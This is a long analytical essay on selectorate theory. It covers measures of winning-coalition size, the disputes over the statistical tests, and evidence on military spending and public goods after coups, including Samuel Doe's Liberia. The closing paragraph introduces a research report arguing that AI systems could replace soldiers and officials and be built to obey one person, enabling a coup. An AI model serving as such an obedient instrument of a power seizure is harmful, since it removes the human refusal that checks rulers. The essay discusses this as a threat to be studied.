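Bueno de Mesquita and Smith object that Robinson and Acemoglu's *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2005) leaves no room for buying off some of the poor and treats the revolutionary threat as an external shock. The first objection does not hold for Acemoglu and Robinson's 2001 article, which mentions that Mexico's ruling party gave land to selected groups of peasants in the 1930s. The second is stronger, because Acemoglu and Robinson's elite does not control recessions, whereas a ruler in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's 2008 model can make a revolt less likely to succeed by closing a newspaper.

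Acemoglu and Robinson include repression by force, which the 2008 model lacks, and treat the army as a service the elite can buy at a fixed price. A selectorate theorist would reply that the army's commanders then belong in the winning coalition, and that their price is unlikely to stay fixed.

In both theories small concessions are dangerous, though for different reasons. In the 2008 model, a modest increase in public goods helps people organise before it satisfies them. In another paper, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that small concessions look like weakness and encourage larger demands, so the elite may have to choose between repression and full democracy. Later work has brought the two approaches closer together. Buchheim and Ulbricht extend Acemoglu and Robinson's model to regimes of every size, from one-person dictatorship to full democracy, which is much closer to a scale like W.

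There is good historical evidence that threats lead to reform. Aidt, Leon and colleagues, in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, summarise three of their studies:

- In Europe between 1820 and 1938, a revolution in one country raised the odds of voting reform in neighbouring countries by 75 percent.
- In sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007, riots linked to drought raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points.
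- In Britain, the parties in favour of reform would probably not have won their majority in 1831 without the rural Swing Riots of the previous months, and the Great Reform Act of 1832 would probably have failed.

The economist Roger Congleton objects that governments passed nearly all such reforms under existing rules, and that many large demonstrations achieved nothing. The second point is less damaging to selectorate theory, which predicts that some rulers will suppress protest. But these studies measure whether reform followed, so they cannot show whether free resources explain why it sometimes did not.

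A ruler may also be able to exploit divisions among opponents. In a model from Ruan's *Essays in Political Economy* (2022), a revolt needs two groups, which would divide the gains according to their power. The government first puts the weaker group at a disadvantage and promises to improve its position later, which gives that group a reason to wait. The government must be able to commit to this plan, which may be hard for a ruler who has just broken the constitution.

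### A new ruler with oil and one without

Suppose two generals seize power, one in an oil exporter and the other in a country that relies on taxes from farms and factories. Both inherit newspapers, trade unions and universities from an elected government. Both have a small group of supporters who are expensive because they are unsure of their places.

The first general can close the newspapers and restrict travel without losing much revenue, then use the oil money to compensate his supporters. If he survives the first months, he has good reason to shrink the coalition. If the second general imposes the same restrictions, he loses tax revenue just when he needs money for his officers. He may have to give the public more, but this weakens the loyalty norm while his officers are still deciding whether to trust him. Selectorate theory therefore predicts that the second general will either fall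 sooner or widen his coalition.

The early months may be riskier for both than the model implies. In the illustration, a ruler can cut public goods from 465 to 233 in a single step. Real governments take time to close radio stations and break up unions, and meanwhile people have a reason to revolt and the means to organise. A general who moves slowly would pass through the dangerous range, but moving fast requires soldiers willing to enforce the closures, and their commanders may add to the number of people whose support he must keep.

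A ruler can also lose free resources. Nicolas van de Walle, a political scientist cited in the companion paper, suggests that international lenders encouraged democratisation in Benin and Zambia when they withdrew support during a crisis. French money helped the governments of Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire survive similar crises without reform. If the oil price collapsed, the first general could be in much the same position as the second, but with a smaller coalition and fewer taxpayers.

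## Can coalition size be measured, and does it predict what the theory says?

No government publishes the size of its winning coalition. Neither general could look up how many supporters he needs, and researchers who compare a hundred countries know even less. The tests in the previous section therefore used a substitute measure, which the theory's creators built from the way each country chooses its leaders.

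### The five-point index

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues introduced their index of W in the 2003 book. They took most of it from Polity, a dataset that scores political institutions around the world. A country gets one point for each of these conditions:

- The regime is not military.
- The chief executive did not inherit the post or win it in a rigged, unopposed election.
- The top post is open to people from outside a ruling family.
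- The country has a competitive party system.

Dividing the total by four gives the score from 0 to 1 used in those tests.

None of these conditions requires counting the members of the coalition. A civilian dictator in a one-party state can score 0.5, because he is a civilian and his post is not hereditary, even if only a dozen men keep him in office. A junta leader who left the army and stayed on as a civilian president could move up a quarter of the scale while depending on the same officers.

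The measure of S is cruder still. It depends only on how a country selects its legislature, and has three possible values. *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid* (Bormann, Eichenauer and Hug, 2016) points out that W is larger than S in 1,513 of 12,459 cases, although the coalition is by definition part of the selectorate. When S is zero, the ratio W/S is undefined. The book adjusts the formula to avoid this, but about 2,000 of the adjusted ratios are still above 1.

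The adjusted ratio also adds almost no information beyond W. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) reports a correlation of 0.99 between the two. Researchers therefore can't tell from these data whether insiders are loyal because the coalition is small or because the pool of substitutes is large, and no one has tested the loyalty norm separately with these measures.

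Bormann and colleagues propose counting ethnic groups instead. Their selectorate is everyone outside the groups that face political discrimination, and their winning coalition is everyone in the groups represented in the executive. Both figures are actual shares of the population, and W can never exceed S. But a dictator whose cabinet includes a minister from each large group would appear to have a coalition of nearly the whole country. The measure is therefore of little use for counting the people who could bring a dictator down, though it may work well for studying which groups benefit from a government.

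### Is W just another name for democracy?

Three of the index's four conditions use components of Polity's democracy score, and W correlates with democracy at about 0.8. If countries with a high W have better hospitals, the reason could be the size of the coalition or something else about democracies.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues knew this and tried to control for democracy, as well as for national income. They used W and S to predict each country's democracy score, then included only the residual, the part the prediction missed, in their regressions. Clarke and Stone show that this has the same effect on the estimate for W as leaving democracy out. The residual is by construction unrelated to W, so the regression attributes to W everything that W and democracy have in common.

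For a single control variable, the error in the estimate for W is

**error = a × b**

where a is how much the control variable rises with W, and b is the effect of the control variable on the outcome. With several controls, the errors add up.

In the original test of national savings, for example, moving from the smallest coalition to the largest raised the savings rate by 12.64 points. Democracy rises by 1.01 over that range and has an estimated effect on savings of −7.74 per unit, so leaving it out biased the result by −7.82. The logarithm of income rises by 3.69 and has an estimated effect of 6.24 per unit, so leaving it out added a bias of 23.04. The two biases total 15.22, which makes the corrected effect of W −2.58, not statistically distinguishable from zero. Most of the apparent effect arose because large-coalition countries are richer and rich countries save more.

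Clarke and Stone re-estimated the results in the book's two main empirical chapters with the actual control variables. Of 70 estimates for W or W/S, 28 lost statistical significance and 5 became significant in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated 64 of the 70.

| Outcome | After the correction |
|---|---|
| Trade, investment, number of doctors, measles immunisation | Effect of W at least as strong as in the book |
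| Life expectancy | Less than a quarter of the published effect of 13.5 years |
| Illiteracy | About a third of the published effect |
| Civil liberties, economic growth | No reliable effect |
| Government spending | Larger coalitions spend less |
| Black markets, construction, corruption | No reliable effect |

The last row is particularly awkward for the theory because the book used those three outcomes to measure private goods. In the theory, a ruler with a small coalition survives by paying insiders, but the corrected tests showed no clear sign of this. Some public health results held up, but they are less central to the theory.

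Clarke and Stone also repeated the tests with a different measure of W/S, taken from the political scientist G. Bingham Powell. Ten results significantly contradicted the theory, only two (for income and openness to trade) supported it, and 17 did neither.

Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who developed the theory, replied in the same issue of the journal with *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008). They accept that their use of residuals was wrong and report new tests without it. In these tests, W has the predicted effect at a statistically significant level on 28 of 31 public and private goods. For 25 of the 31, W explains more of the variation between countries than the other aspects of democracy do.

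The two sides reached these conflicting results using different controls. Clarke and Stone control for a democracy score that overlaps with W, whereas Morrow and colleagues control only for the elements of democracy that are not part of W. The second approach attributes to W the effect of whatever the two measures share.

Which approach is better depends on what causes what. Suppose that rulers who need many supporters allow a free press, and that a free press improves public health. A test that holds press freedom constant will miss that part of the coalition's effect. But if wealth or a habit of compromise produces both large coalitions and good health, a test that ignores it will overstate W's effect. The authors told Clarke and Stone privately that democracy is itself a product of W. That may be right, but it is an assumption that regressions on a five-point index can't confirm. It is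 also hard to reconcile with the book's claim that W outperforms democracy, which requires treating the two as separate.

The authors conceded the statistical error, but both sides kept their conclusions. Gallagher and Hanson remained sceptical after the reply because the new tests used the same weak measures. They also cite Hanson's work on ethnically diverse countries, which found only weak and inconsistent evidence that W affects public goods beyond what ordinary measures of political rights and competition predict.

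In the 2022 Growth Lab discussion, Bueno de Mesquita said that coalition size affects how much economic growth varies but has no significant effect on the growth rate, although the book had linked large coalitions to faster growth. Large-coalition countries grow steadily, while small-coalition countries can boom or collapse, especially when the leader changes.

### The 2022 indicator

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith replaced the five-point index in 2022 with one based on V-Dem, a project that asks country experts to rate political institutions and covers the years since 1789. They use four ratings:

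- **Election body:** how independent the body that runs elections is from the government.
- **Opposition autonomy:** how independent opposition parties are.
- **Barriers to parties:** how easily people can form a party and take part in politics.
- **Closed succession:** how far power passes through a family, the army or a ruling party. This rating counts negatively.

The ratings have different scales, so Bueno de Mesquita and Smith standardise each one by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. A standardised score of −1 means one standard deviation below the average for all countries and years. They then take the mean of the four scores, w, and rescale it:

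**W = (w − lowest w) / (highest w − lowest w)**

Suppose that the lowest mean on record is −1.5 and the highest is 2. A country that scores −1 on all four items gets W = 0.5/3.5, or about 0.14. This places its institutions about a seventh of the way from the most closed on record to the most open. It does not mean that the ruler needs 14 percent of the population, or of anything else.

In *A new indicator of coalition size*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) compared their measure with eight widely used measures of regime type. For each of 30 indicators of what governments provide, they compared how well models using each measure fit the data. Their measure generally did better, both across all countries and among democracies and non-democracies separately.

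The result for non-democracies is an improvement, because the old index barely distinguished between dictatorships and the new one takes thousands of values. But a measure can predict corruption well without measuring coalition size. Independent election officials and opposition parties, for example, expose theft and would probably reduce corruption even if the number of people who could remove the ruler stayed the same. When the outcomes also come from V-Dem, as in a chart of public goods that Bueno de Mesquita showed at Harvard, there is some risk of circularity, because experts who think badly of a government may mark it down on everything.

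The larger problem for studying seizures is that all four ratings describe formal openness. Suppose a dictator controls the election body, has banned the opposition and will choose his own successor. He needs the support of a hundred people, then purges and reorganises the security services until he needs only ten. W has fallen by nine tenths, but this gives no reason to change any of the four ratings.

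Another problem is that the rating for closed succession uses only the highest of the three scores for family, army and party. If a general takes over from a junta and makes the presidency hereditary, the army score falls as the family score rises, so the rating may hardly change even though the ruler might now stop depending on his fellow officers.

An index like this can record the first stage of an elected leader's takeover, when he captures the election commission and obstructs his opponents, but little after that. When a study based on it reports that W shrank under a dictator, it means that the rules on parties, elections or succession became more restrictive. The number of people he depended on may also have fallen, or it may have stayed the same, with the same generals approving every new restriction.

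### What the theory explains within autocracies

In *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, published in 2015, Gallagher and Hanson call selectorate theory "a blunt instrument for understanding authoritarian rule". They doubt that the two groups exist where formal rules don't matter, and they argue that the poor measures undermine the book's findings, including its central claims about how long rulers survive. They also think the theory lost something useful by treating all members of the selectorate as wanting the same things. Susan Shirk had used the concept of a selectorate in a 1993 study of economic reform in China, where what its members wanted was central to her explanation.

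An earlier conference paper, *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance* (Hanson and Gallagher 2012), tests this objection by comparing Taiwan, the two Koreas, Vietnam, and China before and after its reforms began in 1978. Economic results under narrow elites ranged from famine to some of the fastest growth in the world. The measured values of W and S do not reflect the policy changes in China in 1978 or Vietnam in 1986.

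North Korea comes closest to the theory's prediction. Its coalition consists of the ruler's family, senior party figures and military officials, and Hanson and Gallagher argue that economic reform stalls there because the officials who would have to carry it out run the central plan. South Korea was also a dictatorship for decades, but its rulers relied on an alliance with private industry, whose owners profited from growth and wanted roads and skilled workers.

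Selectorate theory predicts that growth will vary a great deal when coalitions are small, so a few spectacular successes don't contradict it. But this doesn't explain the difference between South and North Korea, which is much larger than most of the effects that W is supposed to have.

Hanson and Gallagher's argument has a weakness too. They say that South Korea's and Taiwan's coalitions were "arguably" no larger than those of their communist rivals, but also that a coalition's size is hard to determine even from close study of one country. If so, nobody can be sure that a coalition stayed the same size when policy changed. Deng Xiaoping's reforms, for example, may have made more provincial officials essential. That is speculation, but the published measures can't rule it out.

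The critics' charge of circularity is harder to answer. Selectorate theory counts political rights as public goods and predicts that large coalitions will produce them. But a coalition can hardly be large unless many people already have the right to take part in choosing the ruler, and both measures of coalition size (W) give countries higher scores for competitive politics. A correlation between high W and political freedom is therefore close to true by definition. Tests on clean water or measles vaccination avoid this problem, so they deserve more weight.

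### What the measures miss about insiders

Even an exact count of W and S would not measure how secure coalition members feel. In Zeilberger's version of the model, a leader must spend more to keep insiders who doubt their places, so two regimes with the same W and S could spend very different amounts. China was a one-party state under both Hu Jintao and Xi Jinping, but Hu left the party leadership largely intact, while Xi's anti-corruption campaign sent many senior officials to prison.

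Zeilberger illustrates the difference with parameters from Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's 2008 article and a coalition of 300. When insiders are sure of their places, the ruler supplies 352 units of public goods and keeps a surplus of about 20,800. When they are as unsure of their places under him as under his rival, he supplies 602 units and keeps nothing. The equations imply that the second ruler supplies more and keeps less, but the amounts look wrong. At the published levels of public and private goods, he would spend about 136,000, more than his revenue of about 124,000. Solving the equations again gives roughly 500 units of public goods instead of 602.

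If insiders' doubts about keeping their place force the ruler to pay them more, they may want to feel less safe. They would then have a reason to permit purges or to unsettle their own ranks. In the square-root example with W = 1,000, an insider with only an even chance of a place in each later round goes without private goods half the time, but the ruler has to spend nearly three times as much. On balance, a place in the coalition today is worth about 31 percent more than when it was secure.

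This result differs from the earlier conclusion that members oppose purges, because in that case the ruler dropped people for good and needed fewer supporters afterwards. Here he still needs a thousand and has to compensate them for the risk. The calculation assumes that losing one's place means living like everyone else. An official who expected to be shot would find the extra pay less attractive.

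Zeilberger also expects spending to be less stable in autocracies, since insiders' confidence can change quickly. Hosni Mubarak had ruled Egypt for three decades when his supporters stopped believing that he was a safer choice than whoever came next. This shift took less than a month in early 2011, so formal institutions barely had time to change.

### Is there a fixed number to measure?

Every measure of W assumes that a country has some definite number of essential supporters. More fundamentally, Gehlbach and colleagues argue that selectorate theory takes W and S as given, but that a theory of dictatorship should also explain why anyone obeys the rules that determine them when no court can enforce those rules. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that about two thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions.

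A small game shows why the number may not be fixed. It simplifies Roger Myerson's model in which lieutenants abandon a leader who breaks his promises. A ruler with two powerful backers faces a challenge. He survives if both help, falls if neither does, and survives with probability λ if only one does. Suppose a backer who helps gives up 6, and gains 10 if the ruler survives.

With λ = 0.5, a backer who expects to be alone would gain 5 on average but lose 6 by helping, so he stays at home. If he expects the other backer to help, he would gain 10, so he joins in. With the same constitution and the same number of guns, the ruler may therefore survive with two supporters or fall with none, depending only on what each backer thinks the other will do.

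If the ruler acquires a better bodyguard and λ rises to 0.7, helping alone is worth 7 to a backer, which is more than he gives up by helping. Each backer therefore helps whatever he expects the other to do, and the ruler no longer has to worry that both will desert him out of fear that he is finished. He has not changed any formal rule, and no published index would record the difference.

In the first days after a coup, officers are in much the same position as the two backers. A colonel who thinks the garrison will accept the new ruler has good reason to accept him too, and his decision helps convince the next colonel. The number of supporters the ruler needs depends on how many others would resist if those supporters left, and nobody knows that yet. The number needed also depends partly on people's guesses about each other, so one radio broadcast could change it.

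Bueno de Mesquita and Smith accept part of this criticism. In the Growth Lab discussion, Smith described their work of the previous 25 years as "a very static theory". They answer that rulers change W themselves. In their 2008 article, the danger of revolution leads some rulers to shrink the coalition and others to enlarge it. In their 2022 study, they add the danger of a coup and test the idea. They first estimate each ruler's risk of a revolution or coup, then use the estimates to predict how W will change between the year before and two years after. They report that these estimated risks predict changes in institutions at least as well as actual coups and revolutions do.

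This explains why a ruler would want a different W and when he might dare to change it, but not what makes the new number binding. If a ruler with a hundred supporters decides he needs only fifty, that doesn't make the other fifty harmless. The 2022 measure obscures this problem because it changes when a government rewrites its rules on parties and elections. A new ruler can quickly change those rules by decree, but not the number of generals able to remove him.

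The coalition theory of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin does not need a fixed W. But it assumes that everyone knows how powerful everyone else is, which is a strong assumption in the week after a coup. The theory also does not explain what the government spends on the public. An outside researcher would find each member's power at least as hard to measure as W.

After a seizure of power, it seems best to treat W, the size of the winning coalition, as a more or less widely shared belief about how many desertions would bring the ruler down. That belief should become firmer as the ruler survives challenges and people see whose support mattered. Selectorate theory's conditional predictions can still hold. If a ruler comes to need fewer people, for whatever reason, he has less reason to spend on everyone else. But the theory can't supply the value of W right after a coup, and a test that takes it from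 the suspended constitution measures the old regime's coalition.

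## What happens to coalitions and public goods after real seizures?

Measured coalitions tend to shrink a little around a coup. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) used 7,269 country-years from 162 countries to compare their index of winning coalition size (W) one year before each observation year with its value two years after. Coups were associated with a fall of about 0.056 on the index's 0-to-1 scale. In models that also included estimates of the risks each leader faced, the fall was 0.079 when the leader changed that year or the next, and 0.035 when the leader stayed.

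Revolutions had no effect on average, perhaps partly because an uprising can remove a ruler and leave much of the coalition in place. In Egypt, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi became Hosni Mubarak's head of military intelligence in 2010, kept his standing when a mass uprising brought Mubarak down in 2011, served the elected president Mohamed Morsi as defence minister, and then overthrew him in 2013.

When Bueno de Mesquita and Smith let the effect of coups vary with the size of W beforehand, actual coups no longer moved W in any overall direction. Their estimates imply that W rose by about 0.02 where it started at 0.2 and fell by about 0.04 where it started at 0.6, but none of the coefficients behind these two figures is statistically distinguishable from zero. One would expect this pattern if coups in dictatorships mostly replaced one small coalition with another, while coups in freer countries closed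 down parties and elections. A change of leader by any route tended to raise W in the most closed regimes, so a coup against a very narrow dictatorship could be followed by some opening.

The figure of 0.056 is hard to interpret because the coup variable includes failed attempts, so the average mixes seizures of power with cases where the ruler survived and perhaps purged the plotters. The figure of 0.079 is closer to what happens after a seizure, but some of the leaders it covers may have left office for other reasons, such as an election the following year.

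The index also gives a country a lower score when power passes through the army, so a military takeover can reduce W simply because of how the index is built. If the average of the four ratings ranges from −1.5 to 2, as the earlier illustration assumed, a rise of one standard deviation in the rating for closed succession lowers W by 0.25/3.5, or about 0.07, even if nothing else changes. That is more than the average fall after a coup. The index could therefore fall even if a general depended on more people than the president he removed.

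The study gives fair evidence that the rules on parties, elections and succession become somewhat more restrictive after a coup, mainly where they were fairly open before.

### The effect of expecting a coup or a revolt

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith were more interested in how rulers respond to the risk of a coup, a revolution or a change of leader. Their analysis first estimates these risks from W, protest, income, growth, population and the leader's age, health and time in office, then uses those estimates to predict changes in W.

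W fell by about an extra 0.04 where the estimated risk of a coup was ten percentage points higher, and rose by about 0.014 where the risk of a revolution was ten points higher. If both risks are high, the ruler has to guess which is worse, and W becomes volatile, with no predictable direction.

Middle-sized coalitions contracted the most. In the model that lets effects vary with W, ten extra points of coup risk lower W by about 0.04 from a starting value between 0.4 and 0.5, by 0.02 from 0.2, and by almost nothing from 0.1. A ruler whose coalition is already near the bottom of the scale can't restrict it much further, or at least not in ways the index can measure. High revolutionary risk was associated with expansion in small and middle-sized coalitions but had little effect on the largest.

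The leader's health is probably the most useful variable in the risk estimates, because leaders don't choose to become terminally ill. The study counts leaders as sick if they went on to die of a chronic disease within five years. At a W of 0.5, sickness raised the estimated chance of a coup by about six percentage points. Insiders who expect the ruler to die soon also expect their pay to stop. Robert Mugabe kept the loyalty of Zimbabwe's army while the economy collapsed, but lost it when his health declined and his wife seemed likely to succeed him.

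The first stage predicts coups and revolutions badly. Its variables explain less than a tenth of the variation left after accounting for permanent differences between countries. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expected this, since a ruler who sees a coup coming will try to prevent it. They may be right, but one could defend any model that failed to predict coups the same way.

The second stage is therefore the better test, but its estimate of coup risk is built partly from protest and economic conditions, which may also affect institutions directly. A recession could split a ruling party or bring in foreign lenders who demand reform, whether or not anyone was planning a coup. The fuller version of the model addresses some of this by controlling for growth, income and population, but it does not control for protest.

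Among leaders who kept office, W changed much more under those at high risk of losing it than under those at low risk, but risk made little difference among leaders who lost office. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith suggest that leaders who fail to change institutions in time lose power. The comparison is imperfect because a fallen leader's successor was responsible for part of the change in W over those three years.

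In *Anticipating Instability*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2025) turn this reasoning into a general theory of politics, in which events that never happened help to explain democratisation and its reverse. Melnick and colleagues, two of whom wrote the book, cite it for the prediction that rulers face less danger from coups, revolts and ordinary removal the longer they stay, and they call the evidence for this robust. The 2022 estimates support only part of the prediction. Where coalitions were middle-sized, longer-serving leaders faced fewer revolutions and were less likely to lose office, but time in office had no statistically clear effect on coups. Sudduth also found that dictators who came to power by a coup were safest from another one at the beginning, which is evidence against the prediction.

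### Do rulers become less generous with time?

If a new ruler's supporters cost more, spending should be highest at the start and then decline. Melnick and colleagues test this on 165 countries from 1970 to 2019, using three expert ratings from V-Dem, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

- Corruption in the public sector stands for private goods.
- Equal access to public services, whatever people's political group, stands for public goods.
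- Freedom of peaceful assembly stands for coordination goods.

"Total rewards" is the sum of all three. The table compares the effect of a much larger coalition with the effect of nine more years in office, in standard deviations of each outcome.

| Outcome | W rises from 0.4 to 0.8 | Leader goes from first to tenth year |
|---|---|---|
| Total rewards | Up about 1 | Down 0.13 |
| Public goods | Up about 0.4 | Down about 0.1 |
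| Private goods as a share of public and private | Down about 0.25 | Up about 0.1 |
| Freedom of assembly | Up 1.2 | Down about 0.2 |

In the original units, total rewards fall by 0.05 between a leader's first and tenth years in office. They rise by 0.344 when W goes from 0.4 to 0.8, so this institutional change has about seven times the effect of a decade in office. Longer-serving leaders also restricted the press more and presided over more torture, although scores on a separate scale of political terror did not change significantly.

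These results compare a country's long-serving leaders with its newer ones. If stingy rulers last longer than generous ones, as selectorate theory predicts among autocrats, the averages would decline with time in office even if no ruler became less generous.

Melnick and colleagues address this by using leader fixed effects, which compare each leader only with himself or herself over time. The declines in freedom of assembly and the increases in torture remain statistically significant. The other policy results keep the same direction but are no longer significant. The test is demanding because the average leader lasts only about four years, but the evidence that rulers gradually take away freedoms is stronger than the evidence that they gradually cut services.

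When Melnick and colleagues used World Bank figures for health, education and defence spending, the effects were again in the expected direction but not statistically significant. They found the expected decline when they multiplied spending by the rating for equal access. They point out that a large education budget may pay for the foreign schooling of the elite's children, and that the World Bank has the least data on countries with small coalitions, where leaders last longest. But a government that gave everyone equally little would score well on the equal-access rating, which they prefer.

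Another possible explanation is that a new ruler begins with more supporters than necessary and drops the surplus once established. Melnick and colleagues control for the previous year's W, but their index cannot detect cuts to the inner circle. In their data, such a ruler would look much the same as one who merely learned whom to trust, because both would spend less over time. The researchers also considered whether the pattern might arise because competent leaders survive longer, but found no support for this when they measured competence by economic growth.

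Most of the leaders in these data did not seize power, so applying the results to a new junta takes some guesswork. Suppose a coup removes a president who has ruled for ten years and lowers W by 0.056, the average in the 2022 study. By Melnick and colleagues' estimates, the smaller coalition reduces total rewards by about 0.047, while the arrival of a new leader raises them by about 0.05, so the two effects roughly cancel. The public might notice little difference at first and then lose services and freedoms over the following years.

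A new ruler may therefore start out relatively generous and gradually shift towards private goods. Early spending on clinics or food would be poor evidence that the ruler intends to keep a large coalition. The speed of this shift is less certain. Melnick and colleagues use the logarithm of time in office, and that choice alone places half of the change between the first and tenth years before the middle of the fourth.

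### Military budgets

After a coup, military spending is the most obvious place to look for payments to supporters. *Coups d'état and Defense Spending* (Bove and Nisticò, 2014) estimates how military spending as a share of GDP would have changed without each of 20 successful and 20 failed coups.

Their technique, the synthetic control method, builds an imaginary twin for each country from a weighted mixture of countries that had no coup. Chile's twin for the coup of 1973 was mostly a blend of Canada, Malaysia, Sri Lanka, Spain and Gabon. The weights make the twin resemble the real country in the years before the coup, and Chile's match was very close, with average military spending of 2.070 percent of GDP against 2.068 for the twin. The estimated effect of the coup in year t is then

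**effect = Yₜ − Σ λᵢYᵢₜ**

where Yₜ is the country's actual military spending, Yᵢₜ is spending in comparison country i and λᵢ is that country's weight. The weights add up to 1. Bove and Nisticò also ran the procedure on countries that had no coup. If these produced gaps as large as Chile's, Chile's gap could easily be chance.

| Coup | Average change in military spending, in percentage points of GDP | Government afterwards |
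|---|---|---|
| Argentina, 1976 | +1.8 | Junta until 1983 |
| Chile, 1973 | +1.7 | Augusto Pinochet's military regime |
| El Salvador, 1979 | +1.4 | Junta |
| Pakistan, 1999 | −0.5 | General Pervez Musharraf |
| Turkey, 1980 | −0.9 | Military rule, then a return to democracy |
| Portugal, 1974 | −2.9 | Democracy after a two-year transition |

The averages cover the year of the coup and the seven years after it. Bove and Nisticò conclude that successful coups tend to produce a large increase in military spending, and that where spending fell, democratisation was often the reason. Portugal fits that explanation well. Young officers overthrew a dictatorship and ended its colonial wars in Africa, and seven years later military spending was less than a third of the twin's.

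The full results are more mixed than that conclusion implies. Spending rose after 11 of the 20 successful coups and fell after nine, with an average rise of about 0.25 points of GDP. After failed coups it rose by an average of about 0.28 points, although large increases in Zambia and Morocco account for most of that. Successful and failed coups differ more clearly in the size of the change than in its direction. Ignoring direction, spending changed by an average of just under one point of GDP after successful coups and about half a point after failed ones.

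A larger comparison of coups, which Bove and Nisticò cite, found that military spending rises more after a successful coup than after a failed one. It also found that coups are more likely where military spending is low, which suggests that soldiers sometimes seize power to get a larger budget.

Pakistan's military spending fell faster as a share of GDP under Musharraf than before, although he led the army and might have been expected to reward it. Turkey's generals also spent less on the military than expected, though the gap was statistically clear in only a few years. The theory can fit both cases. A ruler who depends on a few dozen commanders can make them rich with land, company directorships or import licences while spending less on tanks and conscripts. If he needs the support of fewer officers than his predecessor did, total spending on them should fall even as each one gets more.

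That flexibility makes the military budget a weak test. The budget combines pay with training, equipment, buildings and operations, and it doesn't separate spending on officers from spending on ordinary soldiers. Argentina's spending peaked in 1982, when it was fighting Britain over the Falkland Islands. The sample also leaves out coups followed by another within eight years, so it omits some of the rulers who tried to buy the army's loyalty and failed.

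### Growth, public investment and social spending

A new ruler has to pay supporters out of a weaker economy. In the International Monetary Fund working paper *Political Fragility*, Aya and Tucker (2026) studied successful and failed coups from 1970 to 2023. They compared coup years with country-years without a coup, weighted to match the coup years on average in resource income, life expectancy, trade, population growth and the number of earlier coups. Growth was about 2.3 percentage points lower in the year of a coup, and cumulative growth was about five points lower after five more years.

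The later losses disappear when Aya and Tucker exclude countries that had another coup within those five years. A single coup seems to cause most of its economic damage quickly, and the lasting harm may come from the coups that follow. Losses were also larger in countries that faced sanctions, though foreign governments may impose sanctions where the coup was already most disruptive.

The public budget changed less than the theory might suggest. The deficit, tax revenue and current government spending showed no significant change as shares of GDP in the year of a coup. Government investment was lower. This may mean fewer public goods, such as roads and power lines, but it may also mean fewer private rewards, because leaders often use construction contracts to reward allies. Current spending could also have shifted from hospitals to the military without changing as a share of GDP. Because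 growth was slower, the same share of GDP bought less than it otherwise would have.

*Do military coups affect economic development?*, a Stockholm School of Economics summary of research at the school, supports the theory more directly. It reports that social spending fell after coups against elected leaders, and interprets the fall as a shift of priorities from the masses to political and economic elites. Such coups should reduce W the most. But they also tended to reverse economic reforms and increase debt, so some of the cuts may be due more to a shortage of money than to a smaller coalition. Social spending is also a broad category, and pensions for civil servants can be closer to private goods than vaccination is.

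### Liberia under Samuel Doe

On 12 April 1980, Master Sergeant Samuel Doe and a small group of enlisted men killed President William Tolbert in his residence in Monrovia. Tolbert had governed through a party dominated by descendants of American settlers, while most ordinary soldiers came from the country's indigenous peoples. Bove and Nisticò mention Liberia as a place where more money for the army might not have prevented a coup, because senior officers and the men under them belonged to different groups.

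Doe's group suspended the constitution, banned political parties and formed a ruling council of soldiers. Ten days after the coup, a firing squad shot 13 senior officials of the old government on a beach. Doe had been only a sergeant before the coup, but his government built a fairly wide coalition. It sharply raised the pay of soldiers and civil servants, and it brought several well-known opponents of Tolbert into the cabinet.

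Doe's coalition narrowed, and several of the civilians were gone within two years. In August 1981, Doe had his deputy, Thomas Weh Syen, and four other council members executed for allegedly plotting against him. In 1983 he removed Thomas Quiwonkpa, the popular commander of the army and another leader of the original coup. The order of these removals fits the idea that powerful early allies are in the most danger. Doe relied increasingly on soldiers from his own ethnic group, the Krahn, whom he had a personal reason to trust.

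The figures from Bove and Nisticò show what the army as a whole received. The gap between Liberia's military spending and that of its imaginary twin changed as follows:

| Year | Extra military spending, in percentage points of GDP |
|---|---|
| 1980 | 0.3 |
| 1981 | 2.2 |
| 1982 | 0.8 |
| 1983 | 0.6 |
| 1984 | 1.4 |
| 1985 | 1.4 |
| 1986 | 3.0 |
| 1987 | 2.9 |

The average is about 1.6 points a year. Up to 1983, the pattern resembles the one Melnick and colleagues predict, with generous spending at first and cuts as the ruler settles in, but then it reverses. Quiwonkpa returned from exile in November 1985 and led a failed coup. Soldiers killed him and took revenge on the ethnic groups associated with him. Military spending was highest in the two years after that, which suggests that a serious threat can make an established ruler's supporters expensive again. A shrinking economy could also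 have raised the army's share of GDP without any extra money going to the soldiers.

The early pay rises were probably the greatest benefit the public received, and they went to people who already worked for the state. Doe's government closed newspapers and, by a 1984 decree, made it a crime to spread "rumours" about officials. Doe won the presidential election of October 1985 with a bare majority after a count that most observers considered fraudulent. An index based on parties and elections could easily record the return to civilian rule as an expansion of W, even though Doe was coming to rely on fewer people during those years.

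Doe also had free resources. The United States gave Liberia several hundred million dollars in the first half of the 1980s, mainly because of its Cold War interests there. The aid then fell sharply, which should have made even a narrow coalition harder to pay.

The rebellion that ended Doe's rule began in December 1989, when Charles Taylor led a small force across the border from Côte d'Ivoire. Taylor had run the government's purchasing agency until he fled the country, accused of embezzlement. He recruited heavily among the people Doe's soldiers had attacked after the failed coup. Prince Johnson, whose breakaway faction captured and killed Doe in September 1990, had been an aide to Quiwonkpa. Doe had excluded these men from his coalition years earlier, but they were still able to bring him down.

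## Which supporters could AI replace, and whom would a ruler still need?

Samuel Doe needed soldiers to take power in Liberia and to keep it. Even dictators have to keep earning the loyalty of their staff, because people can refuse orders. A future ruler might not need human soldiers, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by the research organisation Forethought. Forethought expects that AI could eventually do the work of soldiers, officials and most other workers, and that someone could build these systems to obey a single person.

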